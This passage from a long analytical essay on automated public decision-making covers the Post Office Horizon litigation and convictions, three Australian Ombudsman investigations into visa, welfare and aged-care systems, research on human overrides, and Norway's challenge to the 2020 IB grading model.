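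Each side called an expert. Jason Coyne, for the claimants, searched the error log and support tickets for faults that had altered branch accounts. Robert Worden, for the Post Office, put more weight on the system's safeguards and on statistics. They also had to produce joint statements of what they agreed on, which settled much of the technical dispute. They agreed that they had seen strong evidence of between 12 and 29 separate bugs that caused lasting discrepancies in branch accounts. Because the experts had identified the bugs, Fraser only had to decide which expert was right about the disputed ones, and he could compare what each said with what Fujitsu's engineers had written at the time.

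He also heard from people who had used or maintained the system. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu employee, described how support staff could alter branch data remotely. Angela Burke, who worked in her husband's branch, had lost £150 from the accounts during a system failure in 2016. She tracked down the customer and obtained proof that he had withdrawn the money. Someone with no knowledge of software could understand from this that Horizon had failed to record a real transaction.

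Worden had calculated that the chance of a bug affecting any particular claimant's account in any particular month was tiny. Fraser rejected the calculation because it rested on unsound assumptions, but even a sound average would have been a poor guide to who was innocent. Suppose 12,000 branches each produce 240 monthly accounts over 20 years, or 2.88 million in all, and bugs create large false shortfalls in 288 of them, or one in 10,000. Prosecutors look for large unexplained shortfalls rather than choosing accounts at random. If theft has caused another 288 of those shortfalls, half of the people they investigate will be innocent.

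*Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) lists 29 faults and the years in which each occurred. Fraser accepted most of them as genuine bugs and found that bugs had caused false shortfalls on numerous occasions. He found that the original system, which branches used until 2010, was "not remotely robust". Its successor was somewhat better but still had a significant number of bugs, and only the version introduced in 2017 was far more robust. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert, change or delete transactions without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. He moved much of the technical detail to *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (Fraser, 2019), explaining there that most readers would not need it.

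The trial was about the system, so Fraser did not decide how much of each claimant's shortfall was false. Finding that a bug could cause a shortfall did not establish that it had done so in a given branch in a given month. That would have required someone to compare the branch's records with Fujitsu's detailed audit data, and then with the known bugs. The Post Office had not routinely consulted the audit data even when it was pursuing people for money. The parties settled for £57.75 million shortly before Fraser handed down the judgment, so the planned trials of individual claims never took place.

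### From individual appeals to a class of quashed convictions

The criminal courts could act on Fraser's findings without reconstructing every account, because an appeal court decides whether a conviction is safe, not whether the defendant is innocent. In March 2020 the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, made a group referral. *English law's evidential presumption that computer systems are reliable* (Marshall, 2020) calls it the largest in English legal history.

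The Court of Appeal decided 42 of these cases in April 2021 and quashed 39 convictions. In those 39, the prosecution had depended on Horizon's reliability, with no independent evidence that money was really missing. The court held that the Post Office's failure to investigate and disclose the system's faults had made a fair trial impossible, and that prosecuting these people at all had been an affront to justice. In the other three cases, the judges concluded that Horizon's reliability had not been essential to the prosecution and upheld the convictions.

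This test was fair and reasonably easy to apply, but each person still had to appeal. By January 2024 the courts had overturned fewer than 100 convictions out of more than 900. Some of those convicted had died, and others wanted nothing more to do with courts or the Post Office. That month a television drama about Bates caused a public outcry, and the government announced that Parliament would quash the remaining convictions itself.

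The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 came into force on 24 May 2024. It covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland; Scotland passed its own law. The Act quashed every conviction that met a set of conditions, without requiring an application, a hearing or proof that a bug had affected the defendant's branch. The conviction had to be for an offence such as theft, fraud or false accounting, allegedly committed between September 1996 and the end of 2018. The defendant had to have worked in a post office that used Horizon, and the prosecutor had to be the Post Office or one of the public prosecutors named in the Act.

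By early 2026 the Act had quashed 611 convictions, according to a parliamentary committee report covered in The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from 're-traumatising' redress system* (2026). Although the Act quashes convictions automatically, officials still have to identify the people it covers. The Ministry of Justice had written to another 174 people for information it needed to tell whether the Act applied to them, but they had not replied. One lawyer thought many were too traumatised or mistrustful to respond.

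The constitutional objection is that Parliament makes general laws and courts decide who is guilty. A legislature that can quash convictions it considers unjust might later do so for political allies, or override acquittals. Lady Carr, the head of the judiciary in England and Wales, told MPs in January 2024 that the convictions had been made by courts and that the rule of law requires court orders to be respected. Ministers conceded that the Act was exceptional and would probably clear some people who were guilty. They required claimants to sign a statement of innocence before receiving compensation, and anyone who signed falsely could be prosecuted for fraud.

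The Act also left out convictions that the Court of Appeal had already considered. This avoided overruling the court directly, but people whose appeals had failed stayed convicted, while those who had never appealed were cleared even if the evidence against them was equally strong.

On balance the Act seems justified. A court had made detailed findings about the software, the appeal judges had worked out which prosecutions were unsafe, and the same prosecutor had behaved in the same way for years. Hearing several hundred more appeals would have kept many innocent people waiting to identify a few guilty ones. Parliament needed those earlier judgments to know that most of the convictions were unsafe.

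This matters for Capture, an accounting program that some branches ran from floppy disks on individual computers before Horizon. In March 2026 Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, argued that Parliament should treat Capture convictions like the Horizon ones, according to *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. He thought there were fewer than 30 such convictions. The government had instead left them to the Criminal Cases Review Commission and the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing the first appeal. Courts can manage 30 cases, but the appellants lack the years of disclosure and expert analysis that the *Bates* claimants obtained. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals* reports that the government announced an independent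 investigation into pre-Horizon software in October 2026.

The question that Fraser left open has come up again in compensation claims. By 30 September 2026 the Horizon schemes had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 people, but some claimants had no surviving record of a shortfall. The Department for Business & Trade's *Fixed sum appeals and Shortfall Evidence processes to launch for postmasters* describes rules that require them to show that a Horizon shortfall more likely than not occurred. The Post Office must also look for evidence, and may sometimes accept less than it otherwise would. This adjustment is sensible because the claimants did not control the missing records.

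### The presumption after the scandal

In May 2022 a justice minister said the government had no plans to review the presumption, since it applied widely and defendants could rebut it. By January 2025 the government had reversed its position and asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose.

The Ministry of Justice proposed to limit any reform to evidence generated by software, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud-detection program. It would exclude evidence it regarded as merely captured or recorded by a device, including emails, photographs, breathalyser readings and reports of data extracted from phones. Some limit is necessary, because prosecutors could hardly prove that every phone that had carried a text message was working properly. But a breathalyser calculates its reading, and software selects what an extraction report includes. A better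 test might be whether a fault in the program could have created or changed the fact in dispute.

The ministry stopped taking evidence in April 2025. Nearly a year later it had not proposed a reform, and a group of peers tried to enact one by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. Baroness Chakrabarti's amendment would have abolished the presumption. Courts could still have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the judge was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This would have confined the extra work to cases with a real dispute about the software.

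Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters for years, told the Lords that other countries managed with stricter rules. He cited a letter in which the minister, Baroness Levitt, said that French courts required proof that digital evidence was reliable and unaltered, while German systems had to meet formal test protocols. Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest computer evidence without proper access to the system behind it. This is probably the most important question about the reform, since a defendant without access may never learn that there is anything to challenge. Levitt preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026.

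Members of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, were concerned that requiring proof in every case that a computer worked could have severe consequences, according to the committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). They approved a narrower draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. The draft would encourage parties to comply with existing conditions in the Criminal Justice Act 2003 for business records and for computer output that depends on information a person supplied.

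Those conditions would do little to help someone in the position of the Dalmellington sub-postmistress, because they mostly concern whether the information entered into the computer was accurate, and she had entered the right amount. The same part of the 2003 Act expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set or calibrated. The next set of changes, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not change the hearsay rules, and the presumption remained part of the common law.

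The public inquiry, led by the retired judge Wyn Williams, published its first volume in July 2025, on the harm to victims and the failings of the compensation schemes. Williams found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of Horizon or the Post Office's treatment of them. He also found that several senior Post Office employees had known the original system could make errors. He left who was to blame for a later volume. Police have 53 people of interest in a criminal investigation and aim to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*. The officer in charge has warned that a shortage of money could delay this by up to five years.

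### Three ways to bring technical findings to court

The court in *Bates* relied on experts whom the parties chose and paid. Experts in English civil cases owe their main duty to the court, but opposing lawyers still have a strong incentive to look for weaknesses in their work, and this scrutiny exposed the problems with Worden's statistics. Letting the parties choose experts also protects each side's right to contest the evidence and allows a party to pursue a line of inquiry that an official might think hopeless.

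When a court relies on the parties' experts, justice depends on money and access to records. Misra had an expert but not the records, and most defendants had neither. The *Bates* claimants got both only because a commercial funder backed them, and legal and funding costs took most of their £57.75 million settlement, leaving roughly £20,000 each. Such a court therefore needs strong powers to make the better-informed side disclose its records, and judges willing to use those powers early.

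Dutch administrative courts can turn instead to a neutral body, the foundation STAB, which advises them mainly on environmental and planning disputes. For instance, a judge who cannot tell whether a factory's noise forecast is sound can send STAB questions. Its specialists study the file, visit the site if necessary, speak to the parties and write a report. The parties can respond in writing and submit reports by their own experts before the judge decides. The parties do not pay for STAB's work, so a resident can get the same technical help as a large company.

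This protects the weaker party and gives the judge advice from someone who works for neither side. But the adviser may in effect decide the case. Dutch judges generally accept a STAB report unless it was carelessly prepared or has serious defects, and a resident without an expert will struggle to show either. The system also depends on judges realising that they need help. An English judge who presumed that Horizon was working would have had no reason to send questions to such a body.

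Neutral experts also need access to the system. In 2017 the Netherlands' highest general administrative court considered AERIUS, a program that officials used to calculate nitrogen pollution when deciding on permits. The court held that the government had to publish the program's choices, data and assumptions without being asked, because people could not otherwise challenge decisions based on it. A similar duty on the Post Office would have given Misra's expert something to test.

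The United States has a third arrangement for transport accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates them, determines the probable cause and recommends safety improvements, but federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages. The board's regulations make an exception for investigators' factual reports. Investigators may also testify about what they found, usually in a deposition rather than at trial, but may not give opinions.

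The bar protects the investigation, because airlines and manufacturers supply engineers and technical data to the board and might be more guarded if its conclusions could make them lose a lawsuit. It also keeps investigators out of other people's litigation and leaves the judge or jury to decide who is liable. But it burdens the bereaved, who may have to hire experts to prove a cause the board has already determined, against a manufacturer whose own engineers took part in the investigation.

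The Post Office tried something superficially similar in 2012, when it hired the forensic accountants Second Sight to investigate complaints about Horizon. They reported in 2013 that two bugs had affected 76 branches. But they had no legal power to obtain documents, and the Post Office ended their contract in 2015. An independent board able to demand Fujitsu's error log could have found far more. The American rule that keeps such a board's report out of evidence applies only to damages suits, so it would not have excluded the report from Misra's trial. It would have applied to *Bates*. The claimants there could still have used the investigators' factual findings, but they would have needed an expert like Coyne to explain how the bugs caused their losses.

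## Australia's Ombudsman on visas, job seekers and aged care: judging some errors but not others

After Robodebt, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office had good reason to answer legal questions it had once avoided. Between August 2025 and October 2026, the current Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, reported on three more automated systems. He found that one had unlawfully cancelled a man's visa and that another had unlawfully stopped the benefits of 964 job seekers. The third sets older people's funding for care at home. He found that the health department had run it unreasonably, but he did not test whether the funding levels were right.

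### A visa cancelled over a missing reason

The simplest of the three cases concerned a man the office called Mr D. He was a foreign citizen living in Australia with his wife and two children. The Department of Home Affairs refused him a protection visa, and he applied to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Meanwhile, he held a Bridging Visa A, which allows someone to stay in the country lawfully while waiting for a decision.

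The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes what went wrong. The tribunal split the family's case between two of its divisions and turned down Mr D's request to have one member hear both parts. The General Division set aside the refusal of his visa and sent his application back to the department. Three months later the Migration and Refugee Division sent back his wife's application too, but said it had no jurisdiction over Mr D's application because the General Division had already dealt with it.

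The department's record of this second decision gave the finding of no jurisdiction but not the reason for it. Under the Migration Regulations, a bridging visa can end if the holder did not apply for review in the way the law requires. Once staff had entered the incomplete record, the department's system applied that rule and automatically cancelled Mr D's visa in October 2023, even though he had made a lawful application and won.

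Mr D's lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision and asked for a new visa. Officials told Mr D to apply again, then rejected his application, wrongly stating that he had no protection visa application awaiting a decision. They rejected his second application because nobody had revoked the cancellation. Anderson called this reason factually correct but unreasonable, since the department already had everything it needed to see that the cancellation was unlawful. When Mr D complained, officials replied that they could not review a decision once made and that he should stop complaining about it. His third application succeeded. By then his employer had suspended him, and the family had gone more than two months without its only income.

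Anderson concluded that the department had acted unlawfully and unreasonably. To find the original error, he had to compare the tribunal's decision, the department's record of it and one clause of the regulations. He did not need the source code or an error rate for visa cancellations.

Anderson made six recommendations, including apologies, information about a compensation scheme and a review of how staff record tribunal decisions. Better records would help but may not be enough, because a tribunal can lack jurisdiction either when someone applied too late or when another division has already given them what they wanted. If a program cancels visas without distinguishing between the two, the next incomplete entry could have the same result. Anderson also recommended that the department review whether its safeguards on automated decisions were sufficient. The department agreed to all six,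 but on this one it promised only to review how it had responded to the error.

### Job seekers and the change from "must" to "may"

The job-seeker case affected many more people, but Anderson could still settle the main question by reading. Under Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, people on unemployment benefits have to complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Those who repeatedly fail to do so without a valid reason collect demerits and can enter a "Penalty Zone". The first failure there costs them one week's payment and the second costs two weeks'. After the third, they lose the benefit and must wait four weeks and reapply.

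An official at Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, decided whether the person had a reasonable excuse for each failure. If the official was not satisfied and recorded the third failure, the computer cancelled the payment at once.

Until April 2022 this matched the statute, which said that the decision-maker "must" reduce or cancel the payment. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials also had to consider whether losing the payment was an appropriate response in the person's circumstances. The government's explanatory memorandum gave the example of someone who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

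The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) describes how the old process continued after the amendment. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which was responsible for the policy, told Anderson that it had planned no changes because the amendment was meant to reflect existing practice. Anderson replied that Parliament had enacted a broad discretion. Officials did not exercise it, and the computer gave them no opportunity to do so after they had recorded the failure. The legislation allows the department to use computer programs to make decisions, so automation was not unlawful in itself, but nobody had considered the question that the new wording required someone to answer.

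The same report puts the number of people affected between April 2022 and July 2024 at 964. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* mistakenly gave the number as 9,642, probably because a footnote marker, a small "2", directly follows "964" in the report. Information Age's *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1,009 job seekers' benefits* added another 45 people, whose payments the system had cancelled under a related section after the department's secretary ordered a pause in July 2024.

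Neither agency's quality checks had caught the mistake. The department eventually found it, but Anderson criticised a significant delay between finding it and the pause. He learned of the problem only when officials briefed his office in late November 2024. According to InnovationAus' *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations*, he thought the department had apparently chosen to pass the risk of these decisions to job seekers rather than bear it itself.

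In a separate technical examination, the consultancy Deloitte compared the computer system with the department's policy and business rules. It reported in June 2025 that the system was increasingly unstable and said it could not vouch for the system's decisions. Deloitte found design flaws that Anderson could hardly have discovered by reading legislation. But he could establish that the 964 cancellations were unlawful without knowing whether the software was stable, because even a perfectly reliable program would have cancelled the same payments.

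Some of these people might have lost their payments even if an official had considered their circumstances. Finding that no official exercised the discretion does not settle how an official should have exercised it. A tribunal would have to look at each person's situation to decide that. Anderson instead asked the agencies to plan how they would find and correct errors, possibly for large groups at once. He also told the department not to resume these cancellations until its systems complied with the law.

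The agencies accepted all seven of his recommendations, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025). A second report, in December 2025, examined whether the decisions were fair and how the agencies were compensating people. In its *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman’s report* (2025), the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations accepted the recommendations addressed to it. The government also announced A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers who would consider individual circumstances, according to The Point's *Welfare advocates criticise federal government response to report* (2026).

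### How interview answers become a funding level

Aged care raised a harder question. In November 2025 the government launched Support at Home, a program that pays for help such as cleaning and meals so that older people can stay out of residential care. An assessor interviews each applicant and records the answers in a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool, which combines 11 assessment tools and covers physical, cognitive and psychosocial needs.

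One algorithm uses the answers to place the person in one of eight funding levels, and another assigns a priority category. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* puts annual funding at A$10,731 for level 1 and A$78,106 for level 8. An error of one level can cost someone between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, so two people with the same recorded answers should get the same level.

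The hard part was deciding how much support each set of answers should qualify someone for. Ideally, researchers would assess many older people, record what care they needed, and then check whether people at each level did well with the care they received. The Hindustan Times article finds no public evidence that anyone did this. The designers instead asked experts to score how much support someone would need based on their answers.

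Suppose three experts read the same answers and estimate that the person needs 8, 10 and 15 hours of help a week. If the designers use the average, the program will allow 11 hours for everyone who gives those answers. This would be consistent, but it wouldn't show that 11 hours was enough, because the expert who said 15 might have been right.

The article also argues that the error rates of the 11 component tools compound when the program combines them. Whether they do depends on the method of combination. If the program adds up scores, an error that raises one score may offset an error that lowers another. If a rule makes a level depend on one particular answer, a single error in that answer could change the level.

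The assessor might notice such a mistake but cannot choose a different level to correct the outcome. The government removed the power to override the algorithm, against expert advice, because it wanted consistent results. Assessors still help write a support plan and approve some services, but only within limits set by the program's result, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026). Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

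There is a reasonable case for the ban. The department says that money for aged care is limited and that standard rules share it out consistently and equitably. If assessors could change the result, two people with the same needs might get different funding because one had a more generous assessor or a more persistent family. But the rules are fair only if they take account of the relevant needs. Social Mag describes a family's complaint about their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease and substantial needs. The system assigned her a wait of 10 to 11 months, during which such a disease could make the original assessment badly out of date.

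### An investigation of the process around the tool

In February 2026 Monique Ryan, an independent MP, asked the aged care minister in Parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Anderson announced his investigation two months later. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported the investigation and called for human oversight and accessible review (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

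Others worried that the investigation would miss the main problem. MND Australia represents people with motor neurone disease, who can lose the ability to move, speak and swallow within a few years. Its *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) asked Anderson to examine the algorithm itself as well as the complaints about it. An article in HelloCare (2026) said critics compared studying complaints alone to marking wrong answers without checking the formula behind them.

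Anderson's 104-page report, published on 26 October 2026, went well beyond individual complaints to examine the law, the department's public statements and its supervision of the organisations that carry out assessments. He concluded that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes his view that the department had not understood key parts of the legal framework it had created, and perhaps still didn't.

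Anderson also found that the public had no adequate explanation of how answers led to results. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, less than three weeks before the report came out. He welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce an assessment. Reproducing an assessment is a useful test of openness, but it would show only that the program had followed its rules.

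The department's main defence was that it had tested the tool extensively. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the department cited 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it had used to revise the funding algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to Aged Care Guide, officials had told a Senate hearing that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its launch. Trials of the questions can show whether assessors understand them and record answers consistently, but not whether a funding level meets a particular person's needs.

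Anderson also found problems with the human part of the process. The department had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts with assessment organisations or checked that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. It had also made too little use of complaints to detect faults. These findings matter even to someone who trusts the algorithm, because it relies on the answers that assessors enter.

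He thought better explanations would not be enough, and made ten recommendations. The most contentious was to change the law so that officials could substitute their own decision when the program's result was clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. He also called for a comprehensive review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm, clearer information about how to challenge a decision, and stronger audits. Because he had not measured the algorithm's clinical validity, he wanted an independent clinical evaluation.

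The department only noted the recommendation on overrides and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. Ministers promised to consider the report carefully and acknowledged that the system's assessments were not always right.

### What the Royal Commission's recommendations had changed

Anderson also found that the health department had not complied with the Robodebt Royal Commission's two recommendations on automation. The department could have satisfied much of the first, on review and transparency, by itself. The 6 October publication partly met that recommendation, almost a year after the tool began deciding people's funding.

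The second called for an audit body, which the health department could not have created alone, so it seems harsh to blame that department for its absence. Still, the finding identifies a real gap. The Audit Office has listed the assessment system as a possible audit subject, but the audit may never happen.

The same 2022 Act that gave officials discretion over cancellations required the employment department's secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, bias, transparency, privacy and accessibility in digital employment services. Officials drafted a framework and consulted on it in 2022 and 2023. After the Royal Commission reported, the secretary delayed establishing it so that it would be consistent with the government's wider response on automated decisions.

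More than three years after Parliament imposed the duty, job seekers still had no framework. Anderson sensibly pointed out that the secretary could have made one and revised it later. A provisional framework might not have prevented the unlawful cancellations, but waiting for a better one left job seekers without any of the protections Parliament intended.

### Why Anderson could judge two errors but not the third

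Anderson could find the visa and job-seeker decisions unlawful because each case had a standard he could read. Mr D had applied lawfully, although the department's record suggested otherwise. The benefits statute used the word "may", but the program still treated it as "must". A non-specialist could see both contradictions in the documents without having to judge what a migrant or job seeker deserved.

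Such a comparison would not tell him whether a woman with motor neurone disease should be at level 5 or level 7. In the job-seeker case the lack of discretion departed from the statute, but here the law itself had removed the assessor's power to choose. The comparison with Robodebt is also weaker here, because Robodebt's designers replaced the legal test with a different calculation, whereas a home-care decision could follow the current rules exactly and still leave someone with too little help.

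Anderson's office lacked clinical expertise, but he could have hired clinicians to examine a sample of cases, just as Glenn could have obtained a legal opinion in 2017. The clinicians would first have needed to agree on what counted as enough care, and the designers' reliance on expert scores suggests this might have been difficult. They would also have had to assess enough people to distinguish a few bad results from a general tendency to underfund.

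Without that work, he was right not to declare the algorithm accurate or inaccurate. He concluded instead that a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent. The secrecy, the missing checks and the lack of evidence for the current version justified that conclusion. Orange City Life reported that many of the algorithm's outcomes were inappropriate, but the investigation had not established how many were.

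The results of individual reviews don't show how often the tool is wrong. While Anderson's investigation was under way, Aged Care Guide published figures showing that reviewers had upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. Another 215 people had withdrawn their requests, and 102 requests had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed 59 per cent of the decisions they ruled on, but only 24 per cent of all 541 requests counted. Both percentages measure how often reviewers overturned decisions, and they may have overturned some because an assessor recorded an answer wrongly, which would be weak evidence about the algorithm.

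Still, 132 changed decisions are too many to attribute to chance. By comparing the original answers with the reviewers' reasons, the department could find out whether these decisions repeatedly involved the same disease, question or assessment organisation. This comparison would be much cheaper than a full clinical study and could start immediately.

### Would a human override improve the decisions?

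Support for an override grew quickly in 2026. The opposition's aged care spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, introduced a bill to let assessors vary a result they judged clinically inaccurate. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used and give people assessed since November 2025 a right to seek reassessment, according to HelloCare (2026). In November a Senate committee released an interim report with 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* says senators thought the algorithms often underestimated people's needs.

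The government preferred to keep the power with the department. In July it announced a procedure that lets assessors refer results they think are wrong, but Anderson doubted it was enough. On 16 October the government announced a further review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027.

People often use override powers badly, even though such powers sound like an obvious safeguard. In his 2022 article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally could not provide the oversight expected of them. They may accept a program's mistakes or reject its good advice. Green also argued that promising human oversight could make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that their proposed oversight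 worked before they relied on it.

Anderson's own cases support some of this. Officials had the tribunal decision proving that Mr D's visa cancellation was wrong, but they refused to correct the cancellation. In the job-seeker system, an official considered every excuse before the computer cancelled a payment, yet officials did not exercise the discretion Parliament had given them. In both cases a person was involved but did not ask the question that would have prevented the harm.

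Research on American bail decisions offers a more direct test, because judges see an algorithm's recommendation and can override it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, first circulated in 2023, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The 10 per cent who did better seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to a striking event.

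A randomised trial suggests that removing the human can also make decisions worse. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues, 2025) reports that giving a judge the recommendations of a risk-assessment tool did not improve the accuracy of decisions on cash bail, but that replacing the judge with the tool would have reduced it.

These findings are compatible, because the value of an override depends on whether the person or the system would do better alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, also found across many tasks that combining people with AI tended to improve performance where the people were better than the AI and to reduce it where the AI was better.

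Nobody has published that comparison for Australian aged care. An assessor who has visited someone's home may notice a dangerous staircase, an exhausted husband or a disease that is quickly getting worse. If the questionnaire does not record these facts properly, the assessor has an advantage that bail judges may often lack. But the department had not checked that every assessor was clinically qualified, and it should at least find out which ones are before giving assessors the final say.

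An override could also affect people other than the one being assessed. On 30 June 2026 more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, according to HeadTopics. If every assessor raised funding for the people they assessed, others might have to wait longer. The size of this effect is uncertain because the program had underspent by A$1.4 billion in a year, which the aged care minister, Sam Rae, blamed on providers' limited capacity.

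On the present evidence, a limited override seems better than either a ban or complete freedom. A qualified assessor could change a result after identifying a relevant fact that the tool had missed or given too little weight, and would record the reason. A second clinician would check a sample of these changes. The clinician should also check a sample of cases in which the assessor accepted the tool's result, to find errors that assessors failed to notice. If assessors kept overriding the result for people with motor neurone disease, the department would have good reason to change the rule for everyone with that disease.

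The department's referral process protects consistency better because fewer people would make the final decisions. But it adds another wait for people whose condition may change within weeks. It makes sense for unusual cases where delay would do little harm, but much less sense for someone rapidly losing the ability to walk or swallow.

The government has also announced an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms, due to report in the first half of 2027. The Senate inquiry will continue until November of that year. To find out whether assessors or the algorithm make better decisions, the reviewers would need to have clinicians assess a sample of people without seeing the algorithm's results, then follow those people long enough to learn whether their care was adequate.

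## The 2020 exam grades: a data protection authority that moved to change the results

Data protection authorities in Europe can give binding orders, whereas Iain Anderson could only recommend changes to Australia's aged care algorithm. In August 2020 Norway's authority, Datatilsynet, notified an international exam organisation of a planned order to redo that summer's grades. Datatilsynet enforces the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Norway applies as a member of the European Economic Area (EEA). It argued that the grades were unfair and that they were inaccurate personal data. The second argument was bold because the EU's highest court had twice declined to let people use data protection law to correct an assessment they disagreed with.

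### Grades that depended on earlier students

The International Baccalaureate Organization (IB) is based in Switzerland and offers a diploma that universities around the world accept. Students receive a grade from 1 to 7 in each subject, and final exams normally count for most of that grade. In spring 2020 the IB cancelled the exams because of the pandemic. It had about 170,000 candidates, according to *Legal challenge possible over IB results* (Tes, 2020).

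The IB calculated students' grades from coursework, teachers' predictions and a factor it called "school context". The law professor Cyndecka, in *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR*, quotes the IB's explanation that this factor came from historical prediction data and was the same for every student in a school taking the same subject at the same level. The factor's purpose was understandable, since some teachers habitually predict grades that are too high.

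A simplified example without coursework shows the difficulty. Suppose ten students at a school took chemistry in an earlier year. Five got the grade their teacher had predicted and five got two grades lower, so the average shortfall was one grade. A model that corrects for this takes one grade off all ten of this year's predictions. If this year's students would have split the same way, the class average is right but all ten grades are wrong.

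The IB said that average scores in 2020 were in line with earlier years, according to Privacy International's *International Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities*. Even if that is true, a strong student at a school with a weak record could still have received a lower grade than they deserved. The IB also insisted that its model was not an algorithm and declined to publish it.

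*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), summarising an article in Wired, explains that the IB made a separate equation for each school but used other schools' results where a school had few past students. Small classes also gave the IB less data, so chance had more influence on their grades.

Some students lost university places or scholarships when the results came out in early July. In Norway, where 41 schools offered IB programmes, students and parents complained to the Ministry of Education and Research. The diploma was not part of the national school system, so the ministry could only ask for more information, which it did in its *Request for information regarding the assessment and awarding model* (2020).

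Students in England had a more direct way to get their grades changed. When the exam regulator Ofqual used its own statistical model for A-levels that August, nearly 40 per cent of grades came out below teachers' assessments. Ministers took the blame and abandoned the model within days. No minister anywhere was responsible for the IB, but the GDPR applied to it because the law covers organisations outside the EEA that offer services to people inside it.

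### The order Norway proposed

Datatilsynet began by asking the IB how it processed students' results and whether it complied with seven aspects of the GDPR. In early August, Datatilsynet sent the IB a draft decision. The fullest English account is by O'Hare and Amparbeng, in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*.

Datatilsynet argued that the grading was unfair because the IB had not graded students on their own demonstrable academic performance. Good students lost marks because earlier students at their school had done badly, and schools new to the diploma lacked the long run of results that might have helped their students. Students could not reasonably have expected to be graded this way when they enrolled. Datatilsynet also found that the model was not transparent enough, since the IB had not disclosed the weight of each factor. On accuracy, it reasoned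 that school context might not reflect a student's actual ability or how the student would have done in the exam.

In its announcement, quoted in Privacy Kit's *we intend to order them to redo the awarding of grades* (2020), the data protection authority called the grades "inaccurate" and the processing unfair. The IB would have to find a fairer and more transparent way to grade the students it had already assessed. If it used a new model, it would have to explain the weight of each factor.

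Datatilsynet proposed to send the grades back to the IB and bar it from using one factor, much as a judge sends back a decision because an official considered something irrelevant. The IB would still have chosen the grades, and a student might have received the same grade again for better reasons.

The findings on fairness and transparency also needed very little technical work. Datatilsynet had 58 employees at the end of 2020, more than half of them in its legal department, and marking exams was not part of its job. But the IB had explained that it applied the same school factor to every student in a subject, so anyone could see that the grade depended partly on other people's work without seeing the code or testing the model.

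Ofqual knew far more about exams, and the IB had shown Ofqual the model before using it and again before issuing results, according to Information Rights and Wrongs' *Ofqual and the International Baccalaureate* (2020). The IB cited Ofqual's approval in its defence. However, Ofqual was not a very independent judge of the idea, because it was also preparing to grade A-level students partly on their schools' past results.

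### The IB's reply and the dispute over jurisdiction

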